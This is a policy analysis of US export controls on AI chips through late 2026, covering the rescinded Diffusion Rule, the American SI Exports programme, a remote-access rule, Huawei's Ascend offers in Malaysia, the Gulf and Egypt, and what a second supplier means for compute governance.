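
The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last full week in office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the rule's chip limits in "advanced GPUs", which correspond to Nvidia's H100.

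| Group | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Most other countries | Includes Malaysia, the Gulf states and Egypt | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Includes China and Russia | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The exceptions for the middle group mattered as much as the limit. An order of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the national limit. A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could double its limit to 100,000. A local company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years. Approved companies from the United States and its close allies could put up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing in any one middle-group country.

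These terms would have favored large American cloud companies. Oracle's planned cluster of up to 131,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia far exceeded the national limit, but Oracle could have sought approval to build it under the 7% rule. A Malaysian competitor would have had to share the national limit or pass a separate security review.

BIS also tried to stop buyers from getting around the limits by renting access to chips. According to JD Supra, for certain shipments to allied countries, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips or rent out access to them outside those countries. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models.

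On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as Kharon reports. Nvidia had publicly opposed the rule. BIS promised a replacement but never issued another worldwide system of limits. BIS also issued its warning about Ascend chips on 13 May, along with guidance on diversion and on chips used to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

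Rescinding the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had criticised as too strict, left small buyers in the Middle East facing tighter controls than the rule would have imposed. Huawei's 2026 bid in Egypt offered computing power equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Under the rule, Egypt could probably have bought that much from Nvidia without a licence. Without the rule, it still needed one under the 2023 controls.

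### The programme to export complete American systems

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems (Executive Order 14320). Huawei can supply a government with chips, software and technicians by itself, but comparable American products come from many companies, so the order called for them to form consortia and offer joint packages. Each package had to include hardware, data preparation, models, security and applications.

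By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work. The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

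American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments and companies the 33 packages to choose from, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Selected consortia get diplomatic support, faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. They must still obtain the licences, and a referral does not guarantee financing. On 30 November a second phase opened for companies that want support for a single deal without offering a complete system.

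No completed sale under the programme appears to have become public by early December 2026. Three weeks is little time to sell a data centre, but more than 16 months had passed since the order, longer than the 12 months in which Huawei offered to finish its whole Egyptian project.

Some packages may also not offer what buyers want. Malaysia, for example, is concerned about American companies holding its data. Nvidia chips in Telekom Malaysia's own buildings would ease that concern. Salesforce, an American business software company, is offering AI agents that would not, because they run on its own cloud platform.

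Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway, so there is good reason to be careful about crediting it with keeping Huawei out. If Humain buys more Nvidia chips through a consortium, Huawei loses nothing, because Humain had already promised not to buy from it. The programme would have displaced Huawei if a government with a serious Ascend offer chose an American package that it could not have got before. Egypt and Malaysia are the obvious places to look for such a case, but neither has announced a decision.

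The largest recent deal seems to have come through direct negotiation. In late November the Commerce Department agreed to allow exports to Qatar worth "tens of billions of dollars" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, even $20 billion would buy 500,000 B300s, which would have more 8-bit computing power than all the Ascends Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The agreement is not evidence that Qatar has paid for the chips or received them.

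### What the rule of November 2026 requires

The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access on the same day it named the 33 consortia. Until then, a Chinese company needed a licence to import Nvidia's best chips or own them abroad, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre because BIS did not treat remote computing as an export. BIS had confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

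The rule mostly keeps that interpretation and regulates the supply of chips to the data centre. Its requirements depend on both who receives the chips and who uses them.

| Recipient in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Chips for other customers | Chips for a data centre serving Chinese companies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Company headquartered in the United States | No licence, if the exporter files reports | Licence |
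| Local company | Licence | Licence |
| Company headquartered in China | Licence | Licence |

The 12 million TPP threshold equals only about 220 B300s or 86 Rubins. Nvidia puts 72 Rubins in a rack, so a Chinese company could rent one rack of Nvidia's newest chips but not two.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work and data as one system, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also covers chips that an operator imported for a permitted customer and later reassigns to a Chinese one. Online shops and social media companies can still rent computing for their recommendation systems, a use BIS considers less dangerous.

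A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues to serve them without one, it may "face future export restrictions". This threat works only because operators want more American chips. An operator that could equip its next data centre with Ascends would have less reason to comply, though BIS would say that installing them breaks the law too.

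The rule puts much of the burden on data centre operators. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, notes that data centres in Singapore will have to check whether their customers are shell companies or subsidiaries with Chinese parents. She also describes a "two-tier operating environment" that favours American cloud companies. Singapore's government said it was talking to American officials about "trusted access" for its companies.

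The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS presented the rule as compatible with promoting American technology abroad (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). That is true for American cloud companies, but local operators need a licence from one part of the Commerce Department to import the American chips that another part is promoting.

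The rule mainly affects Chinese companies' access to the B300 and Rubin. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200. A Chinese company that wants H200s can therefore try to import them, but it has few legal ways to use faster chips other than renting them.

### The argument that restrictions help Huawei

David Sacks, Jensen Huang and others argue that American restrictions hand foreign markets to Huawei. Their reasoning has four steps:

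1. The United States refuses or delays chips, and the customer's demand remains unmet.
2. Huawei offers the customer Ascend chips instead.
3. The customer's engineers write software for Ascend, so the customer keeps buying from Huawei even when American chips become available.
4. Huawei spends the revenue on better chips, which then win customers that the United States never restricted.

If this argument is right, a restriction that looks successful today could leave the United States with less influence in ten years. It applies to sales to China as well as to third countries, but the evidence for each case is quite different.

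Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in Huang's argument. It earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls began, according to McGuire. It also benefits when third countries can buy its chips without waiting for a licence. Huang may still be right, since he probably knows the market better than most officials, but Nvidia would have reason to oppose the controls even if Huawei were no threat.

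McGuire replies that Huawei cannot take the markets because it has too few chips. He calculates that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, they would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even if it made a hundred times as many chips, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's in 2027. McGuire also notes that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which he blames mainly on China's shortage of chips.

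Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, took a position between the two. In June 2025 he told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. He added that the low number was little comfort, given China's global ambitions. His estimate was probably too low, but he was right that Huawei would look for foreign customers despite the shortage.

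### How well each step holds up

Huawei approached the Gulf states while they were waiting for American licences, which fits the argument that US restrictions create openings for Huawei. But Malaysia considered Ascend chips in May 2025 and again in September 2026, when Malaysian companies could still import Nvidia chips without a US licence. Its interest seems to have come more from concern about data than from a lack of American supply.

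Relaxing the controls would not always meet demand in third countries. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Nvidia could barely keep up with orders from the United States. While Nvidia sells every chip it can make, blocking a sale to Egypt costs it little immediate revenue because the chip goes to another customer, but Nvidia may still lose its place as Egypt's main supplier.

The November rule could provide a clearer test, because it makes local companies in five countries wait for chips they could previously import freely. No such company publicly switched to Ascend in the rule's first weeks. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres. If Chinese tenants leave, local companies could rent the Nvidia chips those tenants were using.

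There is good evidence that Huawei makes offers, but no known offer has exceeded a few thousand chips. McGuire's totals are evidence against the claim that Huawei could replace Nvidia across whole regions, but they do not rule out a few small sales to governments that Huawei or Beijing particularly wants as customers.

Lock-in to Huawei is still mostly a prediction, because no foreign customer is known to have run a large Ascend cluster long enough to become dependent on it. Software lock-in currently helps Nvidia. Tools that let developers write for both kinds of chip weaken that advantage, but they would also make it easier to leave Huawei later.

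Lock-in would probably be stronger in a surveillance system like the one Huawei and iFlytek offered Egypt. Replacing the system would mean connecting new software to police cameras and the population register and retraining users, which would be harder than changing the chips.

The argument for displacing Huawei in third countries is weakest in its claim that export revenue helps fund the company's research. The Egyptian order would have brought Huawei roughly $70 million, while the chips that DeepSeek plans to install would cost about 80 times as much. Exports on this scale can't make much difference to Huawei's research budget, and money alone would not get the company the chipmaking machines and foreign memory that the United States and its allies restrict.

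The revenue argument is much stronger inside China. The best evidence for it so far is Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026), which reports that the three companies began moving money to Chinese suppliers within weeks of an American restriction. The sums are not public.

Yet licensing H200 sales to China did not keep Chinese customers with Nvidia either, because Beijing was steering them towards domestic chips. Huang's argument assumes that customers would buy American chips if they could, which is reasonable for Egypt or Malaysia but a poor assumption for China, whose government has decided to build its own industry.

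The evidence therefore supports a narrower argument, that slow or unpredictable American licensing gives Huawei an opening in countries that want a few thousand chips, but not yet a large market or much money. The United States could easily close most of that opening, for instance by letting small orders through without a licence, as the Diffusion Rule would have done.

### Is this like Huawei's rise in mobile networks?

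People who worry about Ascend exports often cite mobile networks as a precedent. In the early 2000s Huawei was a minor supplier outside China, and Western companies dominated the market. By the late 2010s Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. When the United States began urging other countries to exclude Huawei from their 5G networks, many already relied on its equipment, and replacing it would have cost them billions.

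Huawei won these customers partly on price, often undercutting its European rivals by a wide margin. The China Development Bank, a Chinese state lender, also helped by setting up a $10 billion credit line for Huawei's foreign customers in 2004, which it later raised to $30 billion. A poor country's phone company could therefore get the equipment and the loan together. Huawei also built networks quickly and sent engineers to places that its rivals neglected.

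Huawei's Ascend offers resemble its 5G offers in some ways. Huawei promised Egypt a fast schedule and a complete system when American companies had shown little interest in the country. Cheap state loans could also offset the high price of Ascend chips, though no such loan for an Ascend purchase appears to be public. The American export programme, with its diplomats and referrals for financing, seems partly meant to avoid repeating the experience with 5G.

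The biggest difference is that Huawei had plenty of equipment to sell in the 2010s, because it could order advanced chips from TSMC, buy parts from American companies, and expand production when it won a contract. Today a large foreign order for Ascends would compete with DeepSeek's orders for the same chips, and low prices and state loans won't win Huawei much of a market if it cannot deliver.

The United States is also in a stronger position than it was in telecoms. By the 2010s no American company made complete mobile networks, so Washington was asking governments to choose more expensive Swedish, Finnish or South Korean equipment over Huawei's. In AI, most customers already prefer American products.

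Software gives Nvidia an advantage over Huawei that Huawei's telecoms rivals never had. A data centre that switches to Ascend may have to ask its customers to rewrite their programs. Phone companies could switch to Huawei without their customers noticing, because mobile networks follow common international standards and an iPhone works on a Huawei network without any changes.

Accelerators also become outdated much faster than phone masts. Network equipment can stay in use for ten years or more, and early 5G equipment worked best with 4G equipment from the same maker, so one contract often led to the next. Nvidia releases a faster generation of chips roughly every year, and a data centre may want to replace its accelerators after about five years. The United States will therefore have another chance to win back a country that buys Ascends in 2026, as will Huawei with customers that chose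 Nvidia, who will be buying again around 2031, when Huawei may have far more chips to sell.

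## What the cases show about denial when there is a second supplier

Huawei has sought foreign customers for Ascend since at least mid-2025, but none of its known offers has led to a confirmed large installation outside China.

| Case | What Huawei offered | Quantity | Intended use | What the United States did | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2025 | Ascend chips of an unspecified model, through private companies | 3,000 | A national AI system running a DeepSeek model | Had just warned against using Ascend chips, and rebuked Malaysia privately | One reported server with eight chips |
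| Malaysia, 2026 | Ascend 910C | Unclear | Sovereign AI for government, military and intelligence data | Raised security objections, and later required licences for many Nvidia shipments | None |
| Gulf states, 2025 | Ascend 910B, and remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 | Low thousands | Not specified | Approved up to 70,000 GB300s for two companies | None |
| Egypt, 2026 | Ascend 950, possibly with some 910Bs | 2,008 | Military, surveillance and other government systems | Began organising a rival offer | None; Egypt has announced no winner |
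| Overseas cloud service, 2026 | Rented time on Ascend 950s | Up to 1,024 chips per cluster; total unknown | Training and running models | No known action against the service | Open since 30 November; no named customers |

### What the cases share and where they differ

Washington took the known offers of chips seriously, even though they were small and most of the likely users were governments or organisations close to them. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) argues that the Egyptian sale would be worth more to Huawei as a precedent than as revenue. The sale would follow more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia and show that Huawei can deliver the 950DT.

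Buyers may have held back because they feared American penalties, or because Huawei had too few chips to make a serious offer. The cases do not separate these explanations well. Bloomberg reported that some Trump administration officials took Malaysia's retreat in May 2025 as evidence that the warning about Ascend worked. But 16 months later Malaysia was considering a chip named in the warning, so the warning may only have delayed a purchase. In the Gulf the shortage clearly mattered, since Huawei kept its best chip for Chinese customers.

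A government that turned down chips Huawei was ready to ship would be better evidence of deterrence, and one that openly bought them would be good evidence against it. Stan notes that, as of September 2026, no government had publicly defied the warning. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because a company can hide a small purchase more easily than a government can hide a national project. Eric Xu's remark about deliveries abroad suggests that some such purchases exist.

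The buyers differed most in what they stood to lose. G42 and Humain could not carry out their plans without American chips, whereas Egypt had no comparable order pending. Malaysia's order was small, but much of the country's data centre business depends on Nvidia. Its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026).

### A simple bargaining model

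A buyer that has to choose one supplier accepts American conditions if:

value of US supply − cost of US conditions > value of Chinese supply − risk of US penalties

"Value" is what the buyer gains from the chips after paying for them. The burden of the conditions includes delays, inspections, customers the buyer has to turn away and any Chinese retaliation for complying. The risk is the probability of a penalty multiplied by the loss it would cause.

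Without a second supplier, the buyer's only alternative is to go without chips. It will therefore accept any conditions that cost less than the American chips are worth. A second supplier lowers that ceiling:

highest acceptable cost = value of US supply − (value of Chinese supply − risk of US penalties)

If the part in brackets is negative, the buyer ignores Huawei and the ceiling stays at the full value of the American chips.

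The next table uses invented figures for a small buyer and a large one. Both gain $30,000 from each American chip and $25,000 from each Chinese one, and American conditions cost them $7,500 per chip. Both see a 10% chance that Washington will punish them for buying from Huawei. Punishment would cost the small buyer $100 million and the large one $5 billion, because the large buyer relies on American suppliers for much more of its business.

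| Illustrative figures, $ million | 2,000 chips | 100,000 chips, if Huawei can deliver 10,000 | 100,000 chips, if Huawei can deliver all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of US supply | 60 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of US conditions | 15 | 750 | 750 |
| **American offer** | **45** | **2,250** | **2,250** |
| Value of Chinese supply | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Risk of US penalties | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| **Huawei's offer** | **40** | **−250** | **2,000** |
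| Highest acceptable cost of US conditions | 20 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The small buyer accepts the American offer by a narrow margin. Suppose Washington also banned the buyer from using the chips for surveillance, and this raised the cost of the conditions from $15 million to $25 million. The American offer would be worth $35 million, and the buyer would choose Huawei.

The large buyer has no real alternative while Huawei can deliver only a tenth of its order. If Huawei could deliver all of it, the buyer would still choose American chips, but the most Washington could demand would fall from $3 billion to $1 billion. And if the buyer put the chance of punishment at 5% instead of 10%, the two offers would be worth the same to the buyer. Huawei's production capacity can therefore weaken the conditions Washington sets before the company wins a large contract.

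G42 resembles the large buyer, and Egypt resembles the small one. Malaysia's order is small, but it has a lot to lose from punishment. If punishment cost the buyer of 2,000 chips $500 million instead of $100 million, the expected loss would be $50 million, which would cancel the whole value of Huawei's chips. This may be why Malaysia has considered Ascend twice without buying.

The model is less reliable when the American offer is uncertain. If Washington refuses a licence, the left side falls to zero, and the buyer will choose even a mediocre Ascend offer if it is worth more than the risk. Washington also does not know how much a buyer values Huawei's chips, so the buyer can exaggerate. Many buyers would like both kinds of chip, and have to choose only if one supplier insists on it.

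A second supplier could undermine denial in four ways, and each needs a separate answer. It could defeat a ban on frontier-scale computing, supply compute for smaller uses such as surveillance, force the United States to soften its conditions, or lead both suppliers to drop safety conditions to win customers.

### Can Huawei defeat a ban on frontier-scale computing?

Huawei probably can't do this for third countries now, though it could help one favoured customer get within a year or two of the frontier. At 30% utilization, an Ascend 950 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 8-bit operations in 100 days. A training run of 10^26 operations, which leading laboratories had passed by 2025, would therefore need about 39,000 chips for 100 days. That is an eighth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026, and many times more than any known offer.

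The requirement also grows each year. If leading training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, a run in the same position relative to the frontier would need about 160,000 of these chips in 2026 and 680,000 in 2027. Beijing would have to supply a foreign customer with as many chips as DeepSeek plans to install for itself, and then several times that number. The 30% figure may also be optimistic.

The overseas cloud service does not change this, because its clusters have at most 1,024 chips. But a third country can run an open Chinese model on a modest cluster without training anything, so denying it training chips would limit its independence more than its access to capable AI.

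### Can Huawei supply surveillance and other small uses?

Huawei could almost certainly fill a small order if the buyer will take the legal risk. The Egyptian order was for about 2,000 chips, a tiny part of Huawei's output. No delivery has been confirmed, which is a reason to doubt Huawei's commitment to exports, but not its ability to fill an order of this size.

Denial was never well suited to preventing surveillance. Software that recognises faces or number plates can run on chips too slow to need an American licence, and a police force can buy more of them if it needs more speed. Controls on cameras, software and companies such as iFlytek are more relevant than a limit on accelerators.

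In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) argues that compute governance should mostly leave small-scale computing alone. On that view, an Ascend cluster in Cairo could seriously harm Egyptians' privacy without weakening control over frontier AI.

### Has Huawei forced the United States to soften its conditions?

The evidence is mixed, partly because Washington can respond to a rival offer in two ways. It can make its own supply more valuable, for instance with financing or faster licences, or it can ask for less in return. There is reasonable evidence of the first, most clearly in the State Department's response to Huawei's bid in Egypt and possibly in the American export programme.

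Evidence of softer conditions is much weaker. The UAE won better treatment in July 2026, but it had no known open offer from Huawei at the time, and BIS gave other reasons. The United States imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia while Malaysia was actively considering Huawei. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that within days Malaysia was also advising its data centres to cut links with seven companies that the United States had blacklisted.

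Adeli contrasts the Diffusion Rule's fixed ranking of countries with the "negotiated inclusion" of 2026, in which each country bargains for access. A Huawei offer has more influence under bargaining, because persuading an official to adjust the terms for one country is easier than getting a worldwide rule changed. That influence is also harder to see, because governments rarely publish what they asked for and failed to get.

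### Will the suppliers drop safety conditions to compete?

There is little sign of this so far, mainly because there are few safety conditions to drop. The known American terms concern smuggling, Chinese users, physical and digital security, and Huawei equipment. None of the published terms requires G42 or Humain to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to limit the size of its training runs.

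The more immediate danger is that competition will discourage both suppliers from adding such terms. In the example above, the buyer of 2,000 chips would leave if conditions cost it another $5 million or more. A safety test that cost $1 million would not drive it away, but Washington might not want to risk requiring one while Huawei was bidding.

Surveillance offers the best available test. The State Department told Bloomberg that authoritarian regimes with too little regard for privacy and human rights can control "untrusted suppliers". If an American consortium offered Egypt the same system for identifying people from a national database, it put winning the contract ahead of Washington's stated concern for privacy. If it refused to build the surveillance system, offered only computing and still won, that would show that buyers accept some limits. Neither the consortium's offer nor Egypt's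 choice is public.

### What each supplier asks of buyers

| Subject | United States | Huawei and China |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's equipment | G42 and Humain promised to avoid Huawei | No known demand to avoid Nvidia |
| Who may use the chips | Licence needed to serve large Chinese customers | No published limit |
| Reporting | Required of the Gulf companies and of some exporters | No published requirement, but Huawei can observe cloud customers directly |
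| Use of the chips | Controls on military and other sensitive uses; terms for individual buyers mostly unpublished | Terms unpublished; Huawei offered Egypt surveillance as part of the package |
| Money and politics | The UAE promised to invest in American AI infrastructure | No known condition tied to an Ascend sale |
| Legal risk | US courts can demand data from American cloud companies | Chinese law covers data in China and may penalise a buyer that cancels because of the American warning |

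The comparison is lopsided because the United States publishes its regulations, while Huawei's terms for exporting Ascend chips are private. Huawei may well ask for things that outsiders don't know about, such as a long maintenance contract or support for its 5G equipment.

American conditions also stay with a chip after the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule can bind an operator that had no part in the original purchase, and it covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the product. A buyer that dislikes open-ended obligations may find Huawei attractive for this reason alone. But an Ascend buyer depends on Huawei for updates and repairs, and Huawei can make new demands when the buyer needs either one.

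### Effects on rules that rely on chips

Many proposals for governing AI would use chips to check what developers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume regulators can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing or combining many weaker chips, but the controls provide none of these abilities. Reuters describes rented capacity abroad as a crucial workaround for Chinese developers, so the assumption about renting had already failed before Huawei opened its own overseas service.

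Location checks are meant to detect smuggling. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Distance delays the reply, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. The chip's maker has to build in or install the feature and protect the key.

Such location checks would still work on Nvidia chips if Huawei exported Ascends. If a rack of B300s moved from Johor to Shenzhen, the delay would still reveal the move. But the United States could not use the checks to count all the accelerators in Malaysia unless Huawei added the same feature, and Huawei is unlikely to let Washington track its chips. Some buyers might also prefer hardware that Washington can't locate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that on-chip tracking would probably give American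 adversaries more reason to build an alternative computing ecosystem.

**Customer reporting** suffers more, because each provider sees only the work done on its own service. A company could train a model on rented Nvidia chips and then run it on Huawei Cloud, and neither provider would know how much computing the company had used in total. Splitting one training run between the two providers would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

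A common threshold would help only if it suited both kinds of chip. The American threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 1,500 Ascend 950s. Huawei's largest overseas cluster totals about 8.2 million TPP, so a customer could rent all of it without reaching the threshold, even if Huawei followed the American rule. A host government could require reports from every data centre in its territory, whichever chips it uses. That would cover Ascends in Kuala Lumpur but not those a Malaysian company rents in Shantou.

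**Limits on large training runs** can work even if some chips go untracked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how many AI chips governments could not quickly locate and bring under monitoring. For these limits, that number matters only above a certain size. At 30% utilization, about 10,600 Ascend 950s would need a full year to perform 10^26 operations, while the 1,408 chips in Egypt's proposed training cluster would need more than seven years. An inspector enforcing a limit of 10^26 could miss the Egyptian cluster without much danger, but would need to find one ten times as large. The number of chips that can safely go untracked falls as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

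Exports make little difference to a worldwide limit, because almost all Ascend chips are in China. Such a limit would need Beijing's agreement whether or not Huawei sold chips to Egypt. If Beijing agreed, Huawei's records and its control over repairs could help enforce the limit abroad. Otherwise, the largest gap would be in Inner Mongolia, where DeepSeek plans its data centre.

### What researchers expect

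Few published studies directly examine chip governance with two rival suppliers, but several address the conditions under which denial works. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives four reasons why chips are convenient to govern: large numbers are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies control their supply chain. It warns that other countries could eventually produce their own chips, which would remove the chance to control chips through that supply chain. But only the fourth reason depends on concentrated supply, so governments could still find and count large clusters if China exported chips, though they would need the host country's cooperation.

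*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also expects pressure to produce alternatives, but judged in April 2025 that the existing controls had worked reasonably well. The implied advice is to avoid adding requirements that make American chips less attractive. This advice is persuasive when applied to buyers who can choose between suppliers, but less so for China, which already has ample reason to replace Nvidia.

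Belfield is harder to place in either camp. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict access to the best chips for countries that do not regulate frontier AI effectively, but would let China regain access by giving verifiable assurances. He accepts that restrictions encourage smuggling and domestic supply chains, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE could resent them. But he doubts that suppliers would send advanced chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by regulating little, because doing so would undercut the suppliers' own security, rules and competitiveness.

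His argument is weaker with a Chinese supplier, which might accept those costs in return for influence. It still partly holds, because Beijing would also have reason to worry about a foreign laboratory building dangerous AI on Huawei's chips, though much less reason to worry about a friendly government's surveillance system.

McGuire makes the most detailed case that denial will keep working. He expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, up from about five times in late 2025. In his median case, Huawei's total computing output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. He concludes that China is increasingly unlikely to send scarce chips to data centres abroad. Huawei has since bid in Egypt and helped build the Shantou cluster for foreign users. McGuire therefore seems to have underestimated its interest in foreign customers, though he has been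 right so far about the quantities.

Much of the disagreement is about time. McGuire's figures stop in 2027, while the warnings about alternative supply chains have no deadline. How soon those warnings come true may depend on memory chips. The Star's *Huawei teases next-gen AI memory chip to take on Samsung, Hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei is preparing to release details of a high-bandwidth memory chip that could surpass the South Korean companies' current products. Huawei has yet to show that it can produce the chip in volume. If it did, the case that denial can last would lose its best support.

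Some researchers want suppliers to coordinate instead of relying on one country's lead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international body that would set technical thresholds, classify buyers and update the rules, while national governments would enforce them. After a sale, inspectors would compare the chips a buyer had declared with those it had installed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports.

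The nuclear comparison offers some encouragement, because the United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s. The two rivals agreed on common export conditions because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing might also share an interest in keeping frontier-scale AI clusters away from terrorists or unstable governments. They are unlikely to agree to restrict ordinary chip sales, since each wants its own chips to spread and American controls are designed to hold back China itself.

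### Three possible outcomes

With one dominant supplier, American chips would continue to provide nearly all the computing in third countries, and Huawei would be limited to showcase projects and customers that the United States refuses to serve. The signs would be Ascend exports of around 1% of Huawei's output, American suppliers winning tenders like Egypt's, and buyers accepting new American conditions without getting much in return. This describes the world in December 2026 fairly well, and Huawei's shortage makes it the most likely outcome through 2027.

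With two exclusive blocs, each supplier would have a group of countries that used mainly its chips and accepted its terms. Contracts would ban the other side's equipment, and Chinese state banks would lend on condition that the borrower bought Ascend chips. Washington might cancel Nvidia licences for any country that installed them. Government software that runs on only one kind of chip could be another sign of exclusive blocs.

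A Chinese bloc would need far more chips than Huawei can spare. If it included countries that now receive a tenth of the computing power Nvidia sells to third countries, Huawei would have to export the equivalent of 230,000 to 575,000 H100s a year to replace those sales, or 26% to 65% of its expected output for 2026. Blocs are therefore unlikely before about 2030 unless Chinese memory production grows very quickly. American policy could make them form sooner by forcing countries to choose between suppliers, since a government that lost its Nvidia licences over one small Ascend cluster would risk little by buying more.

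If governments bought from both suppliers, they would keep most of their computing on American chips and use Ascends for sensitive state data, or as a backup in case the American supply was cut off. They would put the two in separate data centres, hire engineers who could work with both, and write reporting rules that covered any accelerator. The clearest sign of this would be Washington continuing to license Nvidia chips for a country with a working Ascend cluster.

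This seems more likely than exclusive blocs, because it suits buyers and needs far fewer Chinese chips. Renting makes it easier still, since customers can try Ascend for a few months without importing a chip. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports notable demand for Huawei's rented clusters and attributes it to geopolitics and a desire to diversify supply. Customers who want to diversify will presumably keep their American suppliers. Contract renewals will be better evidence of lasting demand than initial sign-ups.
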